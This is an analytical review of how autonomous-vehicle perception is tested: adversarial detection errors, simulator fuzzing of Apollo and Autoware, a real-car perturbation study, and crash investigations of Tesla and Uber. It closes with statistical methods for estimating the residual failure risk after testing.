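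### A high score and a collision

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for detection errors that barely lower a detector's score but make a simulated car crash. They altered the list of detected cars directly instead of perturbing images or point clouds. A tracker kept each car in memory for one second after its last detection, and the planner used the tracker's output to choose a path and speed.

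The search had three steps:

1. Hide one car from the software for the whole drive, and repeat this for every other car. Keep the cases that lead to a collision.
2. Shorten the period in which the car is hidden for as long as the collision still happens.
3. Restore some of the missing detections, with small random errors in position and heading. Keep the change if the score rises and the car still crashes.

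The score was the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with box errors and equals 1 for perfect detection. Every drive in this table ended in a collision:

| Manoeuvre | Missed detections | Average position error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn across traffic | 1 of 390 | 6 cm | 0.98 |
| Right turn into traffic | 27 of 627 | 2 cm | 0.97 |
| Overtaking a parked car | 22 of 728 | 10 cm | 0.96 |
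| Following a car that overtakes | 67 of 682 | under 1 cm | 0.94 |
| Following a car in the lane | 148 of 475 | 6 cm | 0.81 |

The errors were concentrated when the two cars were close, but the score gives those moments no extra weight. Some position errors also occurred in groups that caused tracking errors.

Most of these drives scored higher than 99% of the real nuScenes scenes on which the team had run the fused detector BEVFusion. The comparison favours the altered drives, because the search left detections of the uninvolved cars almost perfect, while a real detector makes small errors on all of them.

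Such collisions may be rare. Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned the system until it survived 100 random samples of typical BEVFusion errors in each scenario without a collision. When they made small random changes to the harmful errors, most of the collisions soon disappeared while the score stayed high. They say they cannot calculate the total probability of these errors.

The CARLA simulation was also simplified. The other cars followed fixed paths and could not brake to avoid a crash, and there were no pedestrians or cyclists. Because the team edited the detections directly, the experiment doesn't show whether any fog, blur or sensor fault would produce the same errors.

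### Pedestrians and a deer in front of Apollo

A simulator that draws the whole scene can test the detector and the rest of the software together. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) connects Apollo 7.0 to the LGSVL simulator. Its fuzzer, SimsV, adds, removes, moves, swaps and turns road users or changes their speed. The simulator then generates matching camera and lidar data and supplies the true positions, so the scene has no pasted edges and the labels need no correction.

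SimsV ran 1,200 five-second simulations. Neuron coverage guided 900, and the number of missed obstacles guided the other 300. In the coverage-guided runs that used both camera and lidar, the median recall was 0.6, so in half of the runs Apollo missed at least 40% of the obstacles on average. (The paper gives this as six out of ten, which is a misreading of the median.) Apollo detected cars in a median of 80% of frames and pedestrians in a median of 30%.

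The team then let the runs that looked most dangerous continue for up to 45 seconds. They report 11 runs with a bad outcome, but list eight collisions, one needless stop and four drives into the wrong lane. These add up to 13, so some runs may appear in two categories. In one collision, Apollo never detected a deer crossing the street. When the team replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, Apollo didn't crash.

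In another collision, unsteady detection led to a planning error. Apollo first planned a path that took a pedestrian into account, then lost the pedestrian for a few frames and replanned without them. Over the four seconds before the final approach, it detected the pedestrian in about 45% of frames. Detection became reliable only half a second before the impact, too late to brake.

The 11 bad outcomes in 1,200 runs do not give a failure rate, because the search was guided, like the earlier ones, and the team continued only selected runs. LGSVL could not supply Apollo with radar data, and Pham and colleagues warn that simulated lidar reproduces surface materials and weather imperfectly. Part of the low detection rate for pedestrians may therefore come from the simulator's 11 pedestrian models rather than from a weakness that Apollo would show on a real street.

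### Rubbish bins beside the road

In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the same version of Apollo and the same simulator, but changed only the objects beside the road. Their fuzzer, TrashFuzz, places bins, benches, trees and hydrants according to 12 rules, most of them from Singapore's street guidelines and the advice of waste companies. For example, a bin must not block a footpath, and a tree must be at least 3 metres from a lamp post. Only 1.6% of random arrangements of seven objects met all the rules.

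The oracle is a set of Chinese traffic laws written as formulas that give a safety margin at each moment. If the limit is 60 km/h and the car's top speed during the drive is 52 km/h, the margin is 8. A margin of zero or less counts as a violation. TrashFuzz changes each object in turn, runs the simulation and continues from the change that affected a margin most.

Apollo violated 15 of the 24 laws. In most cases it hesitated or failed to drive on, for example because it misclassified a bin as a pedestrian and waited for it to cross. One arrangement of bins overloaded the part of the software that reads traffic lights, and Apollo misread a red light as green.

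The team split the laws into 82 specific violations. Apollo committed an average of 7 with no added objects, 13 with one and 20 with seven, so the bins didn't cause all of them. The list of 15 laws doesn't show which ones Apollo would have broken without the bins. The bins came from a library of video game models, and Apollo may recognize real ones better. The overload could depend on the test computers, although Sun and colleagues ran Apollo on a separate machine and reproduced each problem at least three times.

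### Running each scene twice

A tester can find out whether a perturbation caused a violation by repeating the drive without the perturbation. FADE, the fuzzer that Tian, Ding and colleagues present in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, makes this comparison by running Apollo with and without a simulated fault. The faults imitate damage, such as a cracked camera lens or a lidar knocked out of position, and outside interference, such as raindrops on the lens or a strong light shining into the lidar. An evolutionary search varies the faults' settings, and FADE looks for violations that the faults cause.

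One pair of runs is not quite enough to show that a fault caused a violation, because Apollo's behaviour can vary between identical runs. If Apollo broke a rule in 5% of runs with or without the sensor fault, about 48 of 1,000 pairs would show a violation only in the run with the fault, by chance. Repeating each pair several times would remove most of these false alarms.

Tian and colleagues also tried to reproduce the violations with a real car running Apollo and succeeded for more than 60% of them. This supports their findings better than simulation alone could, but up to 40% of the violations were not reproduced.

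A car can react to a perturbation even when its software is working correctly. In *FuzzSense* (Roberts, Teply and colleagues, 2025), the fuzzer inserted a patch of false lidar points into the simulated sensor data of Autoware. A patch beside the lane had no effect, one in the middle of the route made the car slow down, and one close in front made it stop permanently. The paper presents this as a first trial rather than a statistical evaluation. Stopping for what looks like a wall is reasonable, so the result matters only if a real lidar could produce such a patch in empty air.

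### Seventy-two perturbations in a real car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) perturbed the live sensor data of a full-size Volkswagen Passat while it drove itself along a public street. They also applied the same perturbations to recorded data, so the two can be compared directly.

The 31 lidar perturbations came mostly from the benchmarks by Dong and colleagues and Beemelmanns and colleagues. The 41 camera perturbations came from PerturbationDrive, a software library that Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, had introduced for tests on single images and in simulators. Its developers set the highest severity by eye. They strengthened each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, went back one step and divided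 the range into five. (The 2026 paper counts 42 camera perturbations when it discusses the results, but its table lists 41.)

The car used two separate driving systems, neither of which contains a neural object detector. The first is a small neural network that turns a camera image directly into a steering angle, without listing objects. The second, Autoware Mini, removes the ground points from lidar data, groups neighbouring points into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and plans a path around the boxes.

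The tests had three stages:

1. **Recorded data.** The team perturbed a recording of 128 seconds, with 3,840 images and 640 point clouds, and compared each system's output with its output on the clean data.
2. **The car's own computer.** They replayed recordings in the car and measured how long each perturbation took. The limit was 33 milliseconds for an image and 200 for a point cloud.
3. **The street.** They perturbed the live data while the car drove at 20 km/h. The street is 450 metres long and has three bends, parked cars and no lane markings, and these drives covered parts of it. Each perturbation started at its highest severity, and the team tried lower ones only after a failure.

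Some of the most detailed weather simulations were too slow for the second stage. The camera fog simulation took 288 milliseconds per image, and one lidar snow program took about 36 seconds per point cloud. The team therefore wrote simpler versions of lidar fog, rain and snow, based on the exponential fog formula given earlier. The paper's text describes another snow program as fast enough, but its table gives an average of 874 milliseconds.

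### How well the recordings predicted the drives

Lambertenghi and colleagues compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If five perturbations rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on recorded data and 3, 1, 2, 5, 4 on the street, the squared differences add up to 8 and ρ is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

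| Measure on recorded data | Correlation with failure rate on the street | 95% interval | Overlap of the five worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: mean squared steering error | 0.56 | 0.46 to 0.64 | 0 |
| Lidar: share of detections lost | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.61 | 0.40 |

The last column compares the five worst combinations of perturbation and severity on recorded data with the five worst on the street. The two lists had no combinations in common for the camera and two in common for lidar.

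These overlaps are weaker evidence than they look, because the street tests comprised 119 drives, roughly one per combination. If the team drove each combination once, each failure rate is either 0 or 100%. More than 30 camera combinations would then tie for worst, so any choice of the worst five would be arbitrary. Ties also limit the correlation. If half of the drives failed, even a measure that perfectly separated failures from successes would reach only 0.87. The recordings are therefore somewhat better predictors than the correlation of 0.56 suggests, but still not good enough to replace the drives.

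Perturbations that caused larger steering errors did not always cause worse driving. Simulated raindrops caused a mean squared steering error of 0.80, yet the car completed its route at the highest severity. JPEG compression caused an error of 0.35, but the car steered too sharply and failed at the three highest severities. A filter that kept mainly the fine detail of the image caused an error of only 0.10, but the car hit an obstacle after 96% of the route.

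One reason is that squaring an error removes its direction. If the car points 2° too far to the right for three seconds at 20 km/h, it travels 16.7 metres and ends up 0.58 metres off its path. If the error alternates between left and right, most of the deviation cancels out, but the mean squared error is the same. Another reason is that the next image in a recording comes from the correct path whatever the network did, while on the street the network has to steer from wherever its last mistake has taken the car.

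### Collisions with 97% of the detections left

For lidar, the team measured how many of the boxes that the system found in the clean data were still found in the perturbed data. The averages below cover all three severities.

| Lidar perturbation | Detections kept on recorded data | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower field of view | 38.0% | collided at the two higher severities |
| Thinned points, one version | 73.9% | completed the route at the highest severity |
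| Fog | 77.1% | collided at all three severities |
| Large errors in scattered points | 96.5% | failed at all three, twice by collision |
| Thinned points, another version | 96.7% | collided at the two higher severities |
| Uniform noise on the points of objects | 97.0% | collided at all three severities |
| Pieces cut out of objects | 97.4% | completed the route at the highest severity |

Of the two versions of thinning, the one that removed a quarter of the detections was harmless and the one that removed 3% led to collisions, which is the opposite of what the recordings suggested.

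Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the length and timing of the gaps matter more than the total number of missed detections. During the drives, they saw vehicles disappear from the system's output for a few frames. Yet in the drives that succeeded, the system detected on average at least 94% of the vehicles within 5 metres.

A short calculation shows how both can be true. The recording contains five point clouds per second, so ten seconds contain 50. If a parked car is missing from three of them, the system has detected it in 94%. Three separate gaps of one frame would probably do little harm. If the three frames are consecutive, a car moving at 20 km/h drives 3.3 metres with the parked car missing from its map, and the planner may steer back towards the parked car. Repeated gaps can also make the planner switch back and forth between two paths. The pedestrian that Apollo lost for a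 few frames in the SimsV test is a similar case.

The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how long the gaps were, and it gives the detection rate at close range only for successful drives. In several cases, the car strayed further from its path at severities where it later failed, which fits the explanation without proving it. A direct test would hide a parked car in the same share of frames on two drives, using scattered single frames on one and consecutive frames on the other.

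At least two other causes could have contributed. Noise might create small clusters of points in empty space, which the planner would try to avoid. The team's fog also adds false reflections close to the car. The measure on recorded data counts lost boxes but not false ones, and a test that counted false boxes might have predicted some of these failures.

The other possible explanation is delay. The noise on objects took 115 milliseconds per point cloud to compute, during which the car moves 0.64 metres. This is within the team's limit, but the test on recorded data had no such delay. Delay can't explain everything, because the large errors in scattered points took only about 1 millisecond and still caused failures, while another perturbation took 114 milliseconds and caused none. Running the car with the delay but without the noise would separate the two effects.

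The size of the correlations may differ in other cars. Autoware Mini finds objects by the spacing of their points, so noise that breaks up a cluster could affect it quite differently from a neural detector trained on thousands of cars. We can learn even less about detectors from the steering network, since it doesn't output bounding boxes. But a standard score such as AP ignores how long a detection gap lasts and how near the missed object is, so it could overlook the same kind of failure.

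### Retraining for mud and glare

The team also tested whether the perturbations could make the steering network more robust. They added one perturbed copy of each training image, with a randomly chosen perturbation and severity, and kept the originals. Then they drove the original and the retrained network along the full street in real conditions, three times each:

| Condition | Completed drives, original network | Where its failed drives ended | Completed drives, retrained network |
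|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | no failures | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 42% and 62% of the route | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 43 to 60% | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 13%, 14% and 67% | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 35 to 61% | 3 of 3 |

The original network failed 11 of its 12 drives in adverse conditions, while the retrained one completed all 12. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The team alternated between the two networks so that changes in the weather would affect both. In normal conditions, the retrained network was also more accurate, staying about 14% closer to the reference path.

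This is stronger evidence for retraining than most earlier studies provide, because the test used real mud and sunlight instead of further synthetic perturbations. The added images were copies of the originals, so the network didn't benefit from seeing new places. However, it trained on twice as many images, and a version trained for equally long on clean images would show how much that contributed.

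Lambertenghi and colleagues trained and tested both networks on the same street. They trained them in autumn and tested them in winter, with different cars parked along the road, but the bends and buildings were the same. The retrained network may have learned to recognize this street through mud and glare without learning to drive in those conditions elsewhere. Testing both networks on a second street would help settle this, provided the original network can complete it in good weather.

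## Track tests and investigated crashes

Lambertenghi and colleagues drove a real car on a street, but most of the fog and noise in their tests was computer-generated. In track tests and crash investigations, the clothing, sunlight and dust are real, and the sensor data is unedited. However, these sources cover few cases, and investigators often can't see what the detector returned.

### A worker in a neon vest

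Edge Case Research, which grew out of Carnegie Mellon University in 2014, makes Hologram, a tool for stress-testing detectors. The engineering-software company Ansys sells Hologram as part of its own product. According to Ansys's magazine (Ansys, 2020), Hologram runs a detector on unlabelled driving video, then runs it again after blurring or sharpening the frames so slightly that a person would still recognize everything in them. It compares the two sets of boxes frame by frame and flags objects whose detection weakened or vanished. An analyst tags the flagged objects with suspected causes, such as glare or leaves in the background, and looks for patterns.

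The article gives the example of a detector that reliably found pedestrians along a city street but missed a worker at a construction site. It attributes the miss to the training data, which contained nothing like the worker's neon yellow vest.

This account comes from the tool's developer and its commercial partner. The article doesn't name the detector, show the images or report how often the detector missed people in such vests. The explanation is plausible, but the worker also stood in different surroundings from the other pedestrians. Matched controls would separate the effect of the vest from that of the surroundings. If the detector found the same worker in the same frames after someone recoloured the vest grey, the vest would be the likely cause.

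Hologram could flag a worker in a vest only if the video already included one, because blurring the video doesn't change what people in it are wearing. Like other metamorphic checks, it also can't flag a worker whom the detector misses in every version of the video.

### Reflective clothing on a dark track

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization funded by insurers, tested whether conspicuous clothing affects automatic emergency braking. In the tests, reported in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024), an adult-sized dummy crossed the road at night in front of three 2023 cars approaching at 40 km/h. Light towers set the crosswalk's illumination at 0, 10 or 20 lux. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

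The dummy wore one of four outfits: all black, black trousers with a retroreflective jacket, black with retroreflective strips on the limbs and joints, or all white. Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so it looks very bright from a car with its headlights on. Strips on the joints also make the walking motion visible, which helps human drivers recognize a person.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reduction with low beams. A 100% reduction means the car stopped before reaching the dummy.

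| Car | Lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
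| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the CX-5 in 88%, and the Forester in about 2% (one run). Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed down for the dummy with reflective strips under any lighting. The team tested high beams only with the dummy dressed in black and no street lighting. In those runs, the CR-V slowed by 40% and the CX-5 by 68%.

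If one collision is 2% of the Forester's runs, the car made about 50 runs, or roughly four for each combination of clothing and light. Some of the odder differences, such as the CR-V doing better for white clothing at 10 lux than at 20, may therefore be partly chance. The zeros for the strips are less likely to be chance because they recur at all three lighting levels in two cars. The Forester's 82% needs checking because it is the published average for that combination, yet IIHS also says that the car slowed by more than 80% in the run that ended in a collision. If the car stopped completely in the other runs for that combination, it must have slowed by well under 80% in the failed one.

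Clothing and lighting also interact, as occlusion and backlight did in the earlier example. Averaged over the three lighting levels, the CX-5 slowed more for the reflective jacket (58%) than for black clothing (48%), but at 20 lux it slowed more for black clothing. A test at only one lighting level could therefore have suggested that the jacket helped or that it hurt, depending on the level chosen.

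The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating, one step below the highest, in an earlier IIHS night evaluation, in which the dummies always wear a black shirt and blue trousers. Testing with only one outfit has the same weakness as testing with a fixed list of corruptions.

The results do not prove the neon vest story, because the two cases differ in several ways. IIHS tested complete braking systems, so the failure could lie in the camera, the detector, the tracker or the rule that decides when to brake. The tests took place at night with retroreflective strips on black clothing, which need headlights to stand out. Ansys blames the colour of a vest, and neon yellow stands out by day. IIHS also did not test the orange or yellow safety gear that road workers wear.

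The cause is unknown. David Kidd, who led the study, thinks the moving strips probably confounded the sensors. Kidd and Spivey suggest that either the hardware is insufficient or the detection algorithms are "too brittle" for the varied appearance of pedestrians at night. More training images might help if the detector's training data lacked such patterns, but they may not help much if the strips overexpose the camera image.

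An engineer with access to the cars could record the images and the detector's boxes during each run, then repeat the runs with pale, non-reflective strips in the same places. If the car braked with the pale strips in place, glare would be a better explanation than the pattern. Pasting strips into recorded night images would be cheaper, but it would test only the pattern, because real strips can also change the camera's exposure and scatter light in the lens before the image is recorded.

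The track study showed that two cars on sale failed to brake for a dummy wearing clothing meant to make it visible, which no test on recorded images can establish. Road statistics suggest that darkness is also a problem outside the track. According to IIHS, automatic braking for pedestrians reduces the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads.

The study varied little besides clothing and light. Every run used the same speed, an adult-sized dummy and a crossing at right angles. Adding two more speeds, a child-sized dummy, two more crossing directions and a wet road would turn the 12 combinations of clothing and light into 12 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 432, or about 1,700 runs per car at four runs each. An offline test can easily process that many images. Results from three models are also weak evidence about other cars, because sensors differ. IIHS's *Pedestrian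 crash avoidance systems cut crashes* describes an earlier test in full darkness of eight small SUVs, whose systems used one camera, two cameras, a camera with radar, or radar alone.

### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

Since 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating crashes of Teslas in poor visibility. The cars were using "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), a driver assistance system that, despite its name, the driver has to supervise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a car entered an area with conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the Tesla killed a pedestrian.

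By March 2026, the agency had identified nine such crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary of its preliminary evaluation, explains that Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla developed a degradation detection system to accompany this change, which is supposed to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

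NHTSA then opened an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, with six more incidents to examine. This is the last investigative step before the agency decides whether to seek a recall. In July 2026, it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Its 24 parts include a request for an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", as reported in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time for some answers originally due on 12 August. The analysis apparently remained open in October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it without mentioning an outcome. NHTSA has not yet established a defect.

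Perturbation tests could have exposed part of the alleged problem. A tester could add synthetic glare, fog or dust at increasing strength to recordings of a car following another vehicle, and note the strength at which the warning comes on and the strength at which the detector loses the vehicle ahead. The system passes if the warning comes on at the lower strength. Each condition needs its own test, because a system may recognize one kind of degradation and overlook another, as the DRIVE-C baseline did.

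The warning must also leave the driver enough time. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The car travels 45 metres during the reaction and 30² / (2 × 7) = 64 metres while braking, so the warning must come at least 109 metres from the stationary vehicle, or 3.6 seconds before impact at the original speed. Perturbed video could test this timing, provided the haze or glare builds up over the frames as it would on a road.

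NHTSA cites public statements by Tesla, including on an earnings call in April 2025, that a capability called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Edited images may be unsuitable for testing this claim. If the improvement depends on how the software processes raw sensor readings, adding glare to a finished image would bypass that processing. A fair test would need to alter the raw readings or point a real camera at the sun.

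The published summaries don't make clear whether "lost track" means that the detector stopped finding the vehicle or that the tracker dropped it despite some detections. They also leave out how attentive the drivers were. A recording that includes radar could show whether a second sensor would have detected the vehicle ahead, but these cars relied on cameras alone.

Tesla's analysis suggests that an updated degradation detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla began developing this update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

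Nine crashes among millions of cars don't give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the drives through glare or fog that ended safely. NHTSA also believes that crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes.

### Tempe: a pedestrian who kept changing class

The best-documented crash happened on a dry, lit street in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Uber gave the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate cars, the vehicle's data from the trip. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*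 (2019) uses them to reconstruct what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (by radar) | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object (by lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
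| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system detected the pedestrian early and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when it predicted her path. It couldn't calculate a speed or direction from one position, so it treated her as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for longer, it predicted that she would continue along the next lane, as those objects normally do, although she was walking across it.

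Inserting people pushing bicycles into recorded scenes is more relevant here than adding blur or fog, because the weather was clear and the system reported no sensor faults. The oracle would have to check the object's class as well as its box, since a rule that checks only whether the software detected something would have passed most of this sequence. A metamorphic relation could also require an object's class to stay the same from one frame to the next.

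The loss of her earlier positions was a fault in tracking and prediction, which a test of the detector alone would miss. A tester could have exposed it without images by editing the list of detections, the method Sadeghi and colleagues used. If the positions describe a person walking steadily across the road and only the class label alternates, the predicted path should stay roughly the same. In Uber's software, the predicted path would have switched between stopping and following the lane.

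NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the system's design also made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. The software didn't assign a likely destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only from their movement, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. A tester who took the test scenes from the system's design specification would probably have placed every crossing pedestrian at a crosswalk and found nothing wrong.

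Uber had also limited how the car could brake. Deceleration could reach at most a = 7 m/s², and it could build up by no more than j = 5 m/s³, so the car took t = a/j = 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. From a speed v, the distance needed to stop is then

vt − jt³/6 + (v − jt²/2)² / 2a

or about 42 metres at 72 km/h, the car's approximate speed. The recorded speeds put the car about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash, when the software first labelled her a bicycle. Had it predicted at that moment that she would keep walking across, the car could still have stopped. At 1.5 seconds, only about 28 metres remained.

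The software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms might cause needless hard braking. By then, the car could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, and in such cases the software was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually. The car hit her at 63 km/h. By the same arithmetic, braking immediately within the limits would have reduced this to about 56 km/h, or to about 37 km/h with the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber later adopted. Simulating a late detection would have revealed these effects, which a detector's score on recorded images does not measure.

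Volvo's own emergency braking might have provided a backup, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the six seconds before the crash. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators, including its decision to remove the second operator from the car. A perturbation test can't measure these failures of supervision, though a known weakness in the software would have been a reason to supervise more closely.

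Uber's earlier road record gave little warning of the crash. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and none involved an Uber car hitting a pedestrian.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking switched on. It then ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. Uber reported that this version correctly classified the woman when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and that it predicted she would cross and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

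The result is encouraging, but it comes from the company itself, and the new version included so many changes that it's impossible to tell from the replay which ones helped. The company's engineers also knew about this crash when they wrote the software. A harder test would use the recording as a seed and vary it, for instance by removing the bicycle, hanging bags on the handlebars or having the woman walk faster. If the software still predicted her path in variations the engineers hadn't seen, the repair would cover more than this one crash.

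## What a test campaign says about failures it did not find

If Uber's engineers had run their repaired software on 3,000 variations of the Tempe recording and it had passed every one, it could still have failed on the next. Their confidence in the software should depend on how many tests they ran, how they chose them and how closely the tests resembled conditions on the road.

### The rule of three

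If a detector fails each test with probability p and the tests are independent, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3 and the bound rises to 0.15%.

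Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial reported. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to comparing such trials, advises checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. In fuzz testing, the equivalent check is how many of the detector's failures the oracle catches. If a metamorphic relation catches only half of them, 3,000 clean tests give an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%.

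The tests also have to be independent, and altered copies of the same scene are not. If the 3,000 images are 30 versions each of 100 scenes, with a correlation of 0.5 within a scene, they count as about 194 independent tests under the earlier formula for near-duplicates, and the bound rises to roughly 1.5%. Retraining resets n to zero, because the earlier tests without failures were run on a different network.

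### Failure modes seen only once

Most campaigns do find failures, and the tester then wants to know how likely the next test is to show a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is

f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of failure modes that appeared in exactly one test. If 8 failure modes appeared once each in 10,000 random tests, the chance that the next test shows a new one is about 8 / 10,000 = 0.08%, or one new failure mode per 1,250 tests.

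Exactly 8 of the 10,000 tests show a failure mode that none of the other 9,999 show, so a test picked at random from the 10,000 has an 8 in 10,000 chance of being one of them. The next test will be compared with 10,000 tests instead of 9,999, which is almost the same comparison, so its chance of showing a new failure mode is also about 8 in 10,000.

Ecologists use the estimate to judge how many insects in a forest belong to species they haven't caught yet. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzing by treating each test input as a caught insect and the program's behaviour on that input as the insect's species. In the paper's main example, the fuzzer AFL tested a library that decodes JPEG images. A species was a path through the program's code, together with whether the program crashed.

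| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken by exactly one input | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |

AFL found no crash. A first crash would count as a new species, so the chance of a first crash is at most the chance of a new species.

The number of missing species is harder to estimate than the chance of finding one. A common estimate is f₁² / 2f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. After 24 hours, f₂ was 42, which gives about 107 missing paths. This was too low, since AFL found roughly 300 more by the end of the week.

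Counting code paths is little use for a detector, because a typical network performs much the same calculations on every image. The tester has to count failure modes instead, and their number depends on how finely the failures are grouped. If splitting "partly hidden pedestrian" by the type of obstacle turns 8 modes seen once into 20, the estimate rises from 0.08% to 0.2% without any new test. The tester should therefore set the grouping rules before counting. If no test fails, f₁ and the estimate are both zero, which is too optimistic, so the rule of three is safer.

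One test can also reveal several new things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical program that takes a long new branch on its 100th run, which raises the number of code elements seen once from 4 to 1,021. The Good–Turing estimate divides that number by the 100 runs and gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. The paper instead counts the tests that contain at least one such element, which gives 3 / 100. On eight real programs, the median error of this method was a fifth of Good–Turing's. The same correction suits images of crowded streets. If the 8 failure modes came from only 6 images, the estimate is 0.06%.

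### Why guided search makes the risk look smaller

These calculations assume that the tester draws every input in the same way, which a guided fuzzer does not.

Suppose the first 9,000 of the 10,000 tests start from sharp images. The fuzzer then saves a blurred image and derives the last 1,000 tests from it, and 6 of the 8 failure modes seen only once appear in those 1,000 tests. The chance that the next test derived from the blurred image reveals a new failure mode is closer to 6 / 1,000 = 0.6% than to 8 / 10,000 = 0.08%.

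In 2018, Böhme judged the estimates of residual risk reasonably accurate for AFL, a guided fuzzer. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reported that estimators made for unguided fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk in guided campaigns. An engineer who stops testing when the estimated risk falls to the permitted level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that far.

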